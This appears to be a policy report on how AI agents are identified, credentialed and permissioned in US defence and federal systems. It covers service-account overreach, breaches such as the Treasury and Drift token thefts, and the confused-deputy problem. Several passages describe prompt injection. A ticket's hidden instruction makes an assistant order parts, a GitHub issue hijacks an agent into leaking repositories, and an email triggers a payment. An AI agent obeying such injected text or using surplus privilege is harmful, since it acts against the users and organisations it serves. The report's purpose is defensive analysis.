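6. The clerk asks about the pump, and the model's output names "read tickets". The application connects to the ticket system, presents the certificate and signs a fresh piece of data with the private key. The ticket system uses the public key to check the signature.
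7. The ticket system also checks that it trusts the issuer, that the credential is strong enough for the data, and that the certificate has neither expired nor been revoked. It then matches the identifier to the account, finds permission to read unit A's tickets, returns the ticket and logs the event.

The private key never leaves the assistant's side of the connection, so someone who broke into the ticket system could not steal it there and reuse it, as they could with a password. The design also distinguishes keys protected by software, which an intruder may be able to copy, from keys held in hardware, which are much harder to extract. Neither protects against an injected instruction, because the application itself signs the request.

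Renewing a certificate is easier than obtaining the first one. The assistant can authenticate with its current certificate before that expires, or its sponsor can vouch for it again. Using the current certificate keeps a service running without waiting for the sponsor. But one act of vouching could then support a series of certificates for years, even after the assistant has acquired tools that the sponsor never considered.

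In 2020 the department could not carry out all of these steps across the enterprise. It reported that it had no entity data repository, issued certificates to software manually, and lacked department-wide registration and naming for non-person entities. But it called its basic identity management and credentialing for people "mature". This account is six years old, and some of the gaps may have closed. MeriTalk reports that a later department policy makes the Defense Information Systems Agency responsible for enterprise ICAM services and for managing non-person entity access.

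### How the receiving system decides

The certificate grants no permissions. The design centralises identities and credentials but leaves access decisions to local administrators, who understand what a request is for. In step 5, each system's owner granted the assistant permissions in advance, which the department calls provisioning.

Under the alternative, dynamic access, nobody grants the assistant access in advance. When the assistant calls the ticket system, the system passes the assistant's identifier to a policy enforcement point, which requests a decision from a policy decision point. The decision point fetches the resource owner's rule and the attributes that the rule mentions. It may also consider circumstances such as the time of day. If an attribute is missing or has the wrong value, the decision point refuses access.

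Dynamic access suits software whose approval status may change. A rule could admit only services with a current authorization to operate. The assistant would then lose access as soon as its authorization lapsed, provided someone kept the attribute up to date. But that rule alone would let the assistant read tickets in all three units. To limit it to unit A, the decision point would need data showing that the clerk works there, and the assistant's certificate does not identify the clerk.

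Direct authentication, as in step 6, identifies only the process that makes the call. The design also allows an identity provider, a service that authenticates on other systems' behalf, to issue a signed assertion that names both the process and the person it is acting for. The ticket system could then apply the clerk's limits, as AC-6(8) would require. In 2020, however, the department had no enterprise identity provider, and many of its systems could not securely process such assertions.

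The Department of Defense's 2020 strategy also recognises that software may need information for its own operation or as a "surrogate for a person". The parts assistant needs information for its own operation when it checks stock overnight, and acts as a surrogate when it answers the clerk. One certificate can identify the assistant in both cases, but the access rules should differ.

Under the Department of Defense's reference design, an account with nine permissions might also count as privileged. The design's privileged users include administrators, people who approve steps in a workflow, and anyone who needs "a broad set of entitlements" for a job. The examples are all human roles, but elsewhere the design includes non-person entities among its users. An assessor could therefore argue that the assistant is a privileged user and needs extra monitoring. That reading is broader than the NIST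 enhancements on privileged functions, which mostly concern security settings. An assistant that approved purchases would qualify more clearly, because approval authority is one of the design's criteria.

### Rules written for people

The design adopts NIST's three levels of identity proofing for human users. The highest level requires the applicant to appear in person with several good documents. There is no comparable scale for software. A non-person entity gets its first credential because it is registered and its sponsor vouches for it, so the quality of the check depends on how well the sponsor knows the program.

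The October 2025 memorandum on multi-factor authentication excludes non-person entities. Multi-factor authentication requires more than one kind of proof, such as a card and a PIN. The memorandum covers individuals and the roles they hold, and it makes department-approved PKI their normal means of signing in, with listed alternatives where PKI isn't feasible.

The exclusion makes sense because the parts assistant cannot carry a card or approve a phone prompt, and a second secret stored on the same server as the first would add little protection. But the memorandum also bars authorizing officials from allowing password-only sign-in, with specified exceptions, and that rule too applies only to human users. An assessor who found the assistant calling the ticket system with a password would therefore have to object under the 8520 instructions or NIST's controls on authenticators.

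The bias toward human users is more visible in the new process for requesting access. For decades, people requested accounts on the department's systems with DD Form 2875. A December 2025 memorandum ordered a move to automated workflows, which look up facts about the applicant and grant, change or remove access accordingly. The notice in the Department of War's *In the News* (February 2026) presents this as a better way for "personnel" to gain access. The department expects the new process to take hours instead of weeks, and to end access when a person leaves.

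Version 1.0 of the Department of Defense's *DoD ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026) appeared in January. It covered user and administrator accounts but did not mention service accounts. Version 2.0, released in August, extended lifecycle management to applications and services. It also listed "non-human identities or persistent integrations" as high-risk access, along with administrator roles and access that supports financial transactions. The parts assistant would count as high-risk because it is a non-human identity, and probably also because the purchase requests it creates support financial transactions.

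This is an improvement, because an owner can no longer plausibly treat the service account as routine access that a workflow may approve without closer evaluation. But the Department of War's August guide still relies on personnel data, as the path for the clerk and the assistant shows.

| Stage of the workflow | Clerk in unit A | Parts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hiring, transfer or a new role appears in personnel records, or someone submits a request | Someone must submit a request |
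| Identity lookup | The department's Person Data Repository or a similar source | No personnel record |
| Automatic checks | Clearance, citizenship, security training, current post | None of these applies |
| Confirmation of need | Supervisor | Sponsor, if the workflow's owner provides for one |
| Removal | Within 24 hours of the separation notice | No separation notice |

The workflow stops a request when the applicant fails a required check, such as having up-to-date training. Without changes, it might reject the parts assistant for not having taken a security course. The guide doesn't describe a parallel workflow with checks suited to software, such as a current authorization to operate, a named sponsor and an approved list of tools.

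Where official data sources lack a fact that matters, the guide allows a workflow to have its own attribute, with a defined meaning, an owner, a review schedule and a trigger for revocation. One of the guide's examples is "sponsorship status". The maintenance organisation could use this attribute to suspend the assistant when the logistics officer transfers, until somebody else accepts responsibility. It could create another attribute for the approved configuration and have that attribute lapse whenever a developer adds a tool.

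Systems that cannot join the workflow may temporarily keep using DD Form 2875. The system's owner needs the support of the component's chief information security officer and formal approval from the department's chief information officer or a delegate. The exception must have an expiry or review date and a modernisation plan. An owner could use it to manage a service account that does not fit the workflow on paper in the meantime.

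### Zero trust and the fiscal 2027 deadline

The Department of Defense is making these changes as part of its move to zero trust, an approach in which systems check each request instead of trusting whatever comes from inside the network. Under the department's reference design, a zero trust network decides whether to grant access based on the identities and attributes of the user and device, and on circumstances such as location. If it grants access, it opens a narrow path to the requested resource.

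This scheme has a clear place for non-person entities that are devices people use. A clerk's laptop has its own certificate, so the network can refuse access to a genuine clerk on an unknown laptop. A tool call is harder to fit in because it comes from a server, which the network can identify without any information about the clerk.

The deadline is 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027. Resnick (2025), who led the department's zero trust office, said in *Zero Trust Sprint Update* that the office aimed to implement zero trust across all unclassified and secret networks before then. The access workflow has the same completion date.

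Some intermediate dates are less certain. A Department of Defense memorandum required most systems to join an approved identity provider by the end of fiscal 2025, while MeriTalk gives the deadline as fiscal 2026. Both give the end of fiscal 2027 as the deadline for automated account provisioning. Systems that matter to financial reporting had to join an approved ICAM service by the end of fiscal 2026, and the parts assistant's ordering system could be one of them.

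There is little public evidence of progress, especially for software. The workflow guide aimed for 50% adoption across the systems in its scope by 30 June 2026. The August edition marks that phase as finished but gives no adoption figure. For privileged roles, it measures adoption of just-in-time and just-enough access, which gives a user permissions only when needed and only to the extent needed. This measure would also be valuable for agents, but an agency could report full adoption for its administrators while every service account kept its permanent permissions.

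None of the guide's other measures counts non-person entities separately, and its measure of orphaned and dormant accounts could mislead. The guide defines these as accounts "no longer associated with an active user". A service account in regular use but with no recorded sponsor would meet that definition. A properly sponsored one might also meet it if the software looked only for a human account holder. The department could reach its deadline with good figures for human users and still not know how many agents have credentials or what they can do with them.

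### Does a certificate identify an agent?

A certificate shows that the sender controls a particular private key. It therefore identifies whatever the department registered as the holder of that key, which may be a server, a service or, in principle, a single agent.

Three agents that use one server's certificate look like a single caller, as do programs that share an account. Giving each agent its own certificate solves this only if the server prevents each agent from using the others' keys. That is feasible when the agents are separate programs, because operating systems can isolate programs. It is much harder when an agent is just a set of stored instructions and a list of tools that a shared program loads on request, because every agent in that program has the same access to the same key.

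This could matter on GenAI.mil, which has hundreds of thousands of agents. If such a platform used one certificate to call other systems, those systems could not distinguish an agent that drafts award submissions from one that orders pumps. The platform would have to distinguish the agents itself and pass that information on in a form those systems trusted.

Agents that last only minutes can require more registrations and certificates than a manual process could handle. If the parts assistant started a new agent for each question and handled 1,000 questions a day, giving each agent its own certificate would take 1,000 registrations and 1,000 certificates a day. The design includes a registration pattern for short-lived entities, modelled on cloud servers that are started and stopped as demand changes, but in 2020 the department still lacked fully automated processes for non-person entities.

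Time limits set for people are also too long for short-lived agents. If an agent ran for five minutes and its credential stayed valid for another 24 hours, that would be 288 times as long as the agent ran. Such an agent needs a credential that expires automatically, since nobody will send a separation notice.

Under a simpler arrangement, which follows from the design's recommendation on attributes, the assistant would keep one certificate and attach an instance number to each request, so that the ticket system could record which short-lived agent had made it. If ordinary code wrote the number, an injected instruction could not change it. But the ticket system would rely on the assistant for the number, so an intruder who controlled the assistant could assign any request to any instance. The number is probably good enough for tracing mistakes, but it is a poor basis for giving different agents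 different permissions.

Even a certificate for a single, permanent agent provides little information about the agent's current configuration, because the developer can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or add a tool while the certificate remains valid. Conventional software changes too, but a new model can alter which requests the parts assistant makes without any change to its code. The design requires the sponsor to update the register when a configuration change affects an entity's attributes. The design's suggested attributes do not include the model or the tools, so the sponsor would have to add them for the rule to cover changes to either.

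A service certificate is adequate identification for the parts assistant as it stands, because the assistant is a single service with one purpose and the ticket system can tell it apart from other callers. The case for identifying agents individually becomes strong when several share a service but should have different permissions.

### Agents across the intelligence agencies

The Director of National Intelligence, not the Department of Defense, decides how the intelligence community identifies people and software on its own systems, including its top-secret network, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. The community's chief information officer said in August 2026 that the agencies had no unified identity system for agents and that pilots were planned for the autumn.

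All of these problems are harder when agents cross agency boundaries. If one agency's agent queries another's database, the second agency must decide whether to trust an identifier it did not issue, a sponsor it cannot discipline and attributes it has not checked. The department faces the same decision with outside partners. Under its reference design, the department would accept a partner's identifiers if they are persistent and cannot be confused with its own, and would use a partner's attributes only after evaluating their source.

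Persistence is a reasonable condition for an employee or a permanent service, but an agent that exists for five minutes cannot meet it. The receiving agency could instead accept the persistent identifier of the service that started the agent and record the agent's own number only in the log. But that would grant access to the whole service, including any other agents it might start.

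## How do service accounts become too broad, and what harm has followed?

A certificate can prove that a request came from the parts assistant, but the ticket system will then fulfill any request the assistant's account allows. The owner in the example deliberately gave that account nine permissions. With other service accounts, people add permissions over the years when they need something to work quickly.

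Service accounts become too broad partly because people share credentials, rely on keys that rarely change, and grant more access than the work needs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity, describes these habits as decades-old problems that agents are making worse.

### How access outgrows the need

Suppose the maintenance organisation also runs a nightly stock report and an invoice program, and both use the parts assistant's service account. The report reads inventory in all three units, which the account can already do. The invoice program must approve invoices in all three, so an administrator adds three permissions, bringing the account's total to twelve. The report now has all twelve but needs only three, and the parts assistant can approve invoices, although nobody decided that it should. Removing the excess permissions is hard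 because an administrator can't easily tell which program needs which ones.

A static API key is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests to another system's programming interface. NIST says that these keys give broad access to whatever the interface offers, with no way to set finer limits for an agent. They also don't prove who is sending them, and people often leave them readable in configuration files and logs. Developers use them anyway because a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running. NIST also warns that a tightly restricted agent might find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access.

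Access tokens can be narrower, but only if someone defines narrow permissions and the receiving system can enforce them. Many systems offer a few coarse roles instead. If the ordering system had a single "logistics user" role for reading, creating and cancelling orders in every unit, an assistant that only created purchase requests would get all of those permissions.

Service accounts also keep access they no longer need. A developer might let the parts assistant edit tickets during a pilot, then drop the feature and forget to remove the permission. Nobody complains, because the assistant works just as well with the extra permission, whereas a missing one causes an error message and probably a phone call the same day. Owners therefore hear about missing permissions much sooner than unneeded ones, and the account's access grows over the years.

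An agent can also get broad access without a service account. NIST describes people who run agents on their own computers, under their own logins, to write software or prepare documents. Such an agent can act as the user, with the user's access. If the parts assistant ran in the supervisor's session, it would hold only three of its nine permissions, but it might also be able to read the supervisor's mail and staff records. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that some insurers' agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. The logs then show the adjuster making the decision. A review of service accounts would miss these agents.

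### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

A simple way to measure excess access is to list the permissions an account holds, find out from the logs which ones it used over some period, and calculate the unused share:

unused share = (permissions granted − permissions used) ÷ permissions granted

When the clerk asks for a summary of a ticket in unit A, the parts assistant needs one of its nine permissions, so the unused share for that request is 89%. Over a month in which all three units read tickets, check stock and order parts, the account uses all nine permissions and its unused share is zero.

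Both figures are correct. The monthly figure shows whether the owner could delete a permission without stopping anyone's work. The single-request figure shows how much surplus access an injected instruction could use while the assistant handles that request. A hypothetical week of 100 requests shows how much the two can differ.

| Request | Number in the week | Permissions each one uses | Total |
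|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a ticket | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Check stock for a ticket | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Order a part for a ticket | 10 | 3 | 30 |

The average request uses 1.5 permissions, leaving 83% of the account's permissions unused. If the orders came from all three units, a review of the whole week would find no unused permissions. Anyone quoting a rate of unused permissions should therefore say what period it covers. A short period will usually produce a high rate, which a company that sells software for trimming permissions has an interest in reporting.

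Logs also don't reliably show which permissions an account needs. A permission for the annual stock count looks unused in a 90-day log, and removing it would stop the count. With an agent, the more dangerous mistake is to keep an unneeded permission because the log shows it was used. If the instruction hidden in ticket 4471 succeeded, the log would show that the assistant had created a purchase request in unit C, and software that removes unused permissions would leave that permission in place. This can also happen without an attacker. NIST says that agents may try several routes to a goal and, given broad access, may use tools or data that nobody expected.

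The formula also gives permission to read stock levels the same weight as permission to spend money, and it counts "read tickets in unit A" as one permission whether the unit has ten tickets or ten thousand. It is most useful for finding unused permissions, which an owner can usually remove with little trouble.

### Findings at federal agencies

Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, have found serious problems with service accounts. They have mostly published counts of accounts, passwords and missed reviews, so their findings don't show what share of permissions goes unused.

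FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that all network users at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), more than 76,000 people, had access to one highly privileged service account. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, found that any of them could have changed passwords, altered access permissions or taken over accounts that held sensitive data. CBP blamed human error and said it could not accurately track how an account's access changed over time. It has since revoked the excess privileges that it identified, and a scan found no similar misconfiguration.

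The auditors described what an attacker could do, and FedScoop reports no intrusion through the account. The auditors weren't writing about agents, but an agent running in any of those users' sessions could have had the same access, even one set up to draft letters.

CBP also had an incomplete view of its privileged and service accounts because its access management system did not cover all applications, ExecutiveGov reports. An agency cannot calculate how much of an account's access goes unused if the account is missing from its records.

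Earlier DHS audits found similar neglect. DHS OIG's *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2022) concluded that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) did not adequately manage or monitor service account access. HSToday reported that 653 of these accounts had passwords more than a year old, although the department requires annual changes. An old password suggests that nobody has looked at the account for some time. The same neglect would leave old permissions in place, although an old password doesn't itself broaden an account's access.

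The inspector general also found inadequately secured service accounts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access*. DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* recommended removing unnecessary privileges that gave additional users access to a sensitive security account, a smaller version of the problem at CBP. A single careless administrator is unlikely to explain problems in four parts of the department, though these four are not a sample of the whole government.

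Service accounts can also go unreviewed when a policy calls for reviews. The Treasury Department's rules call for monthly reviews of privileged user and service accounts on the operating system behind its Financial Analysis and Reporting System. Staff completed the first review of fiscal year 2025 on 25 September 2025, five days before the year ended, according to Treasury OIG's *Management Letter* (2026). The auditors found that nobody had held the responsible staff to account or checked that the reviews were taking place. The same letter closed an earlier finding about periodic reviews of privileged operating-system access, so this kind of lapse may recur after it is fixed.

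### The stolen key in the Treasury breach

The audits describe exposure, while three breaches in 2024 and 2025 show how attackers used broad credentials. Only the third involved an AI product. The first two involved ordinary software credentials, and published reports on them mention no language model.

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support technicians control a user's computer remotely. Attackers used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to get into one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts, according to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025). They obtained an infrastructure API key there, which also worked on a separate Amazon account that BeyondTrust used to manage its remote support service, as SC Media UK reports. The attackers could use the key to reset local passwords in the support software. The breach affected 17 customers.

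One of them was the Treasury. The Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate in a letter that the attackers had overridden the service's security, reached certain workstations in the Treasury's Departmental Offices and accessed some unclassified documents. It attributed the breach to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on 2 December 2024 and revoked the key three days later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also suspended the customer instances it knew to be affected, and on 8 December it notified the Treasury. By the end of the month, the Treasury had no evidence that the attackers still had access.

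A separate key for each customer would probably have limited the attackers to one customer at a time, and a key that could not reset passwords would have blocked the method they used. Neither change would have fixed the flaw that let them in. Support technicians need to control workstations, so attackers with a key limited to the Treasury's service could still have reached the same computers if that key could reset passwords.

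The Treasury could not have narrowed the key's permissions because the key belonged to its supplier. It could have limited which documents a workstation could open, but it would have had to enforce that limit outside the support software because the attackers had overridden the security there.

### The old test application at Microsoft

Microsoft detected a breach of its corporate systems on 12 January 2024. It identified the attackers as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft describes the route in some detail:

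1. The attackers tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts. One worked, on an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication.
2. From there they took control of an old test application. It used OAuth and still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more applications of their own, and a new user account to approve them.
4. They used the old application to grant a role that gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
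5. They used their own applications to sign in to Exchange Online and collect mail.

The attackers took emails and attached documents from staff accounts, including those of senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff, according to *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024), a Cloud Security Alliance article written by a security vendor.

Microsoft does not explain why a test application had such access. Without that access, the guessed password would probably have given the attackers little beyond a test environment. Narrower access would not have stopped them from guessing the password. Multi-factor authentication might have kept them out, and Microsoft says its policies would now require it for such an environment.

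Microsoft also recommends limiting applications to the specific mailboxes they need. That is good advice for an application that reads mail, but it might not have been enough here, because an attacker who can grant roles can grant a broader role. NIST treats granting permissions as a security function, so the moderate baseline's rules on privileged functions apply to an account like this one.

### The tokens stolen from Drift

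Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to their other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to The Record. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. When CyberScoop reported on the investigation, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

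*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. One query was for up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

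Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google later advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

The attackers took the tokens and queried Salesforce directly, and none of these reports describes anyone misleading Drift's model. Better resistance to prompt injection would therefore have made no difference to the theft. Any product that stores its customers' tokens has the same weakness, whether or not it uses AI.

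Part of the incident shows the value of a narrower grant. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail at a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say that the tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers could not use them to reach the rest of a customer's mail. This isn't a clean comparison with Salesforce, because fewer customers may have used the email connection, but the limit still held after the tokens were stolen.

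The Salesforce tokens gave access to customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. A company that used Drift only to follow up sales enquiries could perhaps have withheld the support cases, along with any passwords in them. But one whose chat agent answered support questions may have needed to leave the cases readable, and would have gained more from removing the passwords than from narrowing the token's access.

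### When broad access is deliberate

An owner may have good reasons to grant broad access. Nobody knows in advance what staff will ask the parts assistant, and some receiving systems don't offer narrower access settings. Administrators also worry about disrupting their systems. DHS OIG found that USCIS had left out some required security settings for this reason. The auditors accept that some limits are impractical, and their recommendations to FEMA on service account settings allow it to apply for a waiver or a formal acceptance of the risk.

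Even when owners can't predict everything an account will need to do, they can usually rule out some permissions. The parts assistant's owner can't predict which tickets people will ask about, but knows that the assistant shouldn't approve invoices. The owner can refuse that permission on the first day and work out later how to fit access to each task, which is harder.

The claim that a system has no finer setting is worth checking each time. Exchange Online can restrict an application to particular mailboxes, so an owner who grants access to all of them needs another reason. If the ordering system has only one role, the organisation can put a small conventional program in front of it. That program would hold the broad role and accept only one kind of request, such as a purchase request for unit A below a set quantity. Someone could still steal the broad credential, but the model's output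 could no longer reach the ordering system's other functions. Writing and maintaining the program may be hard to justify for an assistant that only reads stock levels.

Some in the industry want agencies to go further. MeriTalk reports that John Sahlin, a vice president at the contractor GDIT, argued at a zero trust event held by the company for "zero persistent anything", meaning that agents would get permissions for specific tasks and lose them afterwards. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that agencies should block an agent's connections by default and approve each data source explicitly. Both men work for companies that sell security products or services, and neither offered measurements. Barlet's advice would still have helped in the shared-account example, where the assistant gained access to the invoice system without anyone approving it.

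Granting broad permissions during a trial and removing the unneeded ones later is reasonable, provided somebody does remove them. The Treasury's missed reviews suggest that a policy alone won't ensure this. An expiry date on each trial permission is more reliable because the permission lapses unless someone renews it, so forgotten ones disappear. If the assistant still needs a permission that has lapsed, the resulting error will prompt a complaint.

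## What goes wrong when the agent acts with its own privileges instead of the user's?

Even without its unused permissions, the parts assistant would have more access than any of its users, so it could still act as a confused deputy. Programmers encountered this problem long before language models, and its name comes from an accident with a compiler.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The accident happened as follows:

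1. The compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file in SYSX. So that it could write this file, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
2. Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX.
3. The compiler could produce debugging output, and users could name the file that would receive it.
4. A user who had learned the billing file's name supplied that name.
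5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system correctly found that the compiler had authority to write to SYSX, but it did not check whether the user did.

Hardy considered having the compiler inspect file names. Banning output to other directories would have stopped users from sending it where they wanted. Banning SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct until Tymshare granted the license.

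Hardy says the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let it choose, so a request to open the billing file under the user's authority would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Hardy had an interest in this remedy because he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on the idea, but his diagnosis does not depend on it.

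The clerk can likewise type "unit B" without having access to unit B. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from Hardy's case. A model's choices are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the authority is spread across people, agents and services, and the hostile request can arrive inside a document. In one respect, though, the parts assistant is easier to fix than the compiler, because all of the assistant's tool calls pass through the code that attaches the credential. Hardy would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

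### The condition in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy by two conditions that hold together:

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R  and  (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

Here, s stands for "source", meaning any person, program, file or database. The user who signed in and started the task is s_user, the agent is s_agent, and the resource that the action reaches is s_target. R is the set of pairs in which the first member may access or influence the second. The symbols ∈ and ∉ mean "is in" and "is not in". The formula means that the user may not access the resource but the agent may.

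In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and answers the question.

R does not distinguish between reading and changing, so an assessor applying the condition to the parts assistant would have to treat unit A's tickets, stock levels and purchase requests as separate targets. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) avoids this by pairing each object with a right, such as the billing file with the right to write. It also requires that the user's request caused the program's action.

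Both definitions cover some legitimate behaviour. If ordinary Tymshare users could not write to the statistics file, the update that the compiler had to make whenever they ran a program would meet both definitions. So would the parts assistant's writes to an audit log that clerks must not edit. An assessor should therefore apply the condition to what the assistant does on the clerk's behalf, and list separately the few things it does for its own operation.

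### The clerk asks for unit B's inventory

The clerk in unit A asks how many pumps unit B has. The model outputs a "read inventory" call with the value "unit B", and the application attaches the service account's credential. The inventory system confirms that the account may read unit B's inventory and returns the number.

The clerk may read inventory only in unit A, so the pair (clerk, unit B's inventory) is not in R. The pair (parts assistant, unit B's inventory) is in R, so both halves of the condition hold.

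Without any attack, the clerk has seen something that the inventory system would not have shown them directly. The clerk may not have known the rule, and the model did what the clerk asked. AC-6(8) would limit the agent to the user's rights, which would block this request whatever the model does.

A pump count is fairly harmless, and the organisation may want clerks to find spare parts in other units. If so, it should give clerks that permission openly. Otherwise the assistant's account has in effect changed the access policy, and a reviewer who looked at the clerk's account would not see the change.

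### An order the supervisor did not request

Now the supervisor in unit A asks for a summary of a ticket. Someone has put an instruction in the ticket for the assistant to order parts for unit A. The application fetches the ticket, the model outputs a call to "create purchase request", and the ordering system accepts the order.

The supervisor is allowed to create purchase requests in unit A, so the first half of the condition fails, and this is not a confused deputy under the definition from Siu and colleagues. The supervisor had the right to place the order but wanted only a summary.

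| | Clerk asks for unit B's inventory | Ticket text leads to an order in unit A |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant do it? | Yes | Yes |
| May the user do it? | No | Yes |
| Did the user ask for it? | Yes | No |
| Does it exceed the user's rights or intent? | Rights | Intent |
| Would a limit at the user's rights stop it? | Yes | No |

Siu and colleagues classify the unwanted order as indirect prompt injection. To qualify, an instruction behind the action must have come from an unauthenticated source, and the action must not have served the user's task. They include the second condition because people often want an agent to follow outside text, such as the oven temperature in a recipe. If the supervisor had asked the assistant to order the parts listed in the ticket, the assistant would have been right to use the list. A filter that removed every instruction from tickets would block that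 order as well as the unwanted one.

Judging whether an action serves a task is much harder than looking up a permission. Siu and colleagues treat the judgement as an ideal function that real systems can only approximate, for instance with another language model. Their definition is also unclear in borderline cases. In one of their examples, text on a recipe website determines which payment card a cooking assistant charges for groceries the user did want. They call this a violation in their discussion, but their final formula allows it because the purchase serves the task. A ticket that named the supplier for an order the supervisor had requested would raise the same difficulty.

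Other writers use "confused deputy" for both failures. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it as an agent that uses its legitimate authority for an attacker because of injected content. This definition makes sense if the real requester is whoever wrote the text in the ticket, since that person may have no right to order anything. The definition in *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) also covers rights the requester holds but deliberately left out of the request. The supervisor's order would fit if the request for a summary had carried only the right to read tickets. An ordinary chat message carries no such limit, so the application would have to add one.

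Because of this disagreement, an agency buying a product to prevent "confused deputy attacks" should ask which failure the product prevents. A check on the user's rights would stop the clerk's request but allow the supervisor's order.

A case similar to the supervisor's has already happened. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes how hidden instructions in a malicious GitHub issue (an issue is much like a ticket) hijacked an agent, which then leaked data from private code repositories. If the agent was working for a developer who could read those repositories, it would have passed a check on the developer's rights.

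The problem gets worse when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and text in one message calls for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without saying that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the finance agent, but it cannot detect that the request came from text in an email.

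### What agent frameworks check before a tool runs

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that handles the exchange between the model and its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of specific versions of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The paper examines whether each framework, by default, checks that the particular values the model supplies for a tool call are authorised before it runs the tool.

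None of the three did. They all limit which tools an agent can call, which the paper calls capability gating (a different idea from Hardy's capabilities). LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the named tool and run it with the model's values. They may use a schema to describe the form of the input, but a correctly formed account number can still belong to a thief. Stripe's toolkit also restricts the kinds of action an agent's key permits, but it forwards the amount and customer the model chose. A parts assistant built this way would confirm that "read inventory" is on its list of tools and then run it for unit B.

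Mellafe Zuvic also tested the gap on a mock merchant system, using a fixed output to stand in for a misled model. The output called for payouts to go to an attacker's account, and LangChain's standard code made the change. A companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. The same call was then sent through ScopeGate, a checking program written for the study, which refused it because the account was not on the operator's approved list.

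ScopeGate checks each call's tool, restricted values, amount of money and a key that prevents accidental repeats. It refuses the call if any check fails or causes an error. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model produced over 40 rounds. In a separate test, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. An earlier version failed to apply the spending limit when the amount was not a number.

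One independent researcher wrote the audit, the checking program and the tests, so someone else needs to repeat the results. The study covers default behaviour, and developers can add checks or human approval. It did not examine Stripe's remote server or attack any live system, and it does not report a software vulnerability in the formal sense. It also does not cover the receiving system, which may reject a call that the framework lets through. However, the inventory system would have no reason to reject a call from the parts assistant's nine-permission account.

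ScopeGate would not automatically fix the parts assistant either. Its published steps compare each call with the operator's policy and do not look up the user's rights. If the operator had approved units A, B and C because the assistant serves all three, the clerk's question about unit B would pass. To block it, the operator would need to load a different policy for each user. The money limit might stop the supervisor's unwanted order if it were for forty pumps, but would probably allow an order for one.

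### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) released joint guidance on agents with the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, lists privilege as the first risk because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. It warns that organisations often grant agents too much access at the design stage, such as letting a calendar bot read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. Checking permissions only at start-up is also dangerous, since an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval.

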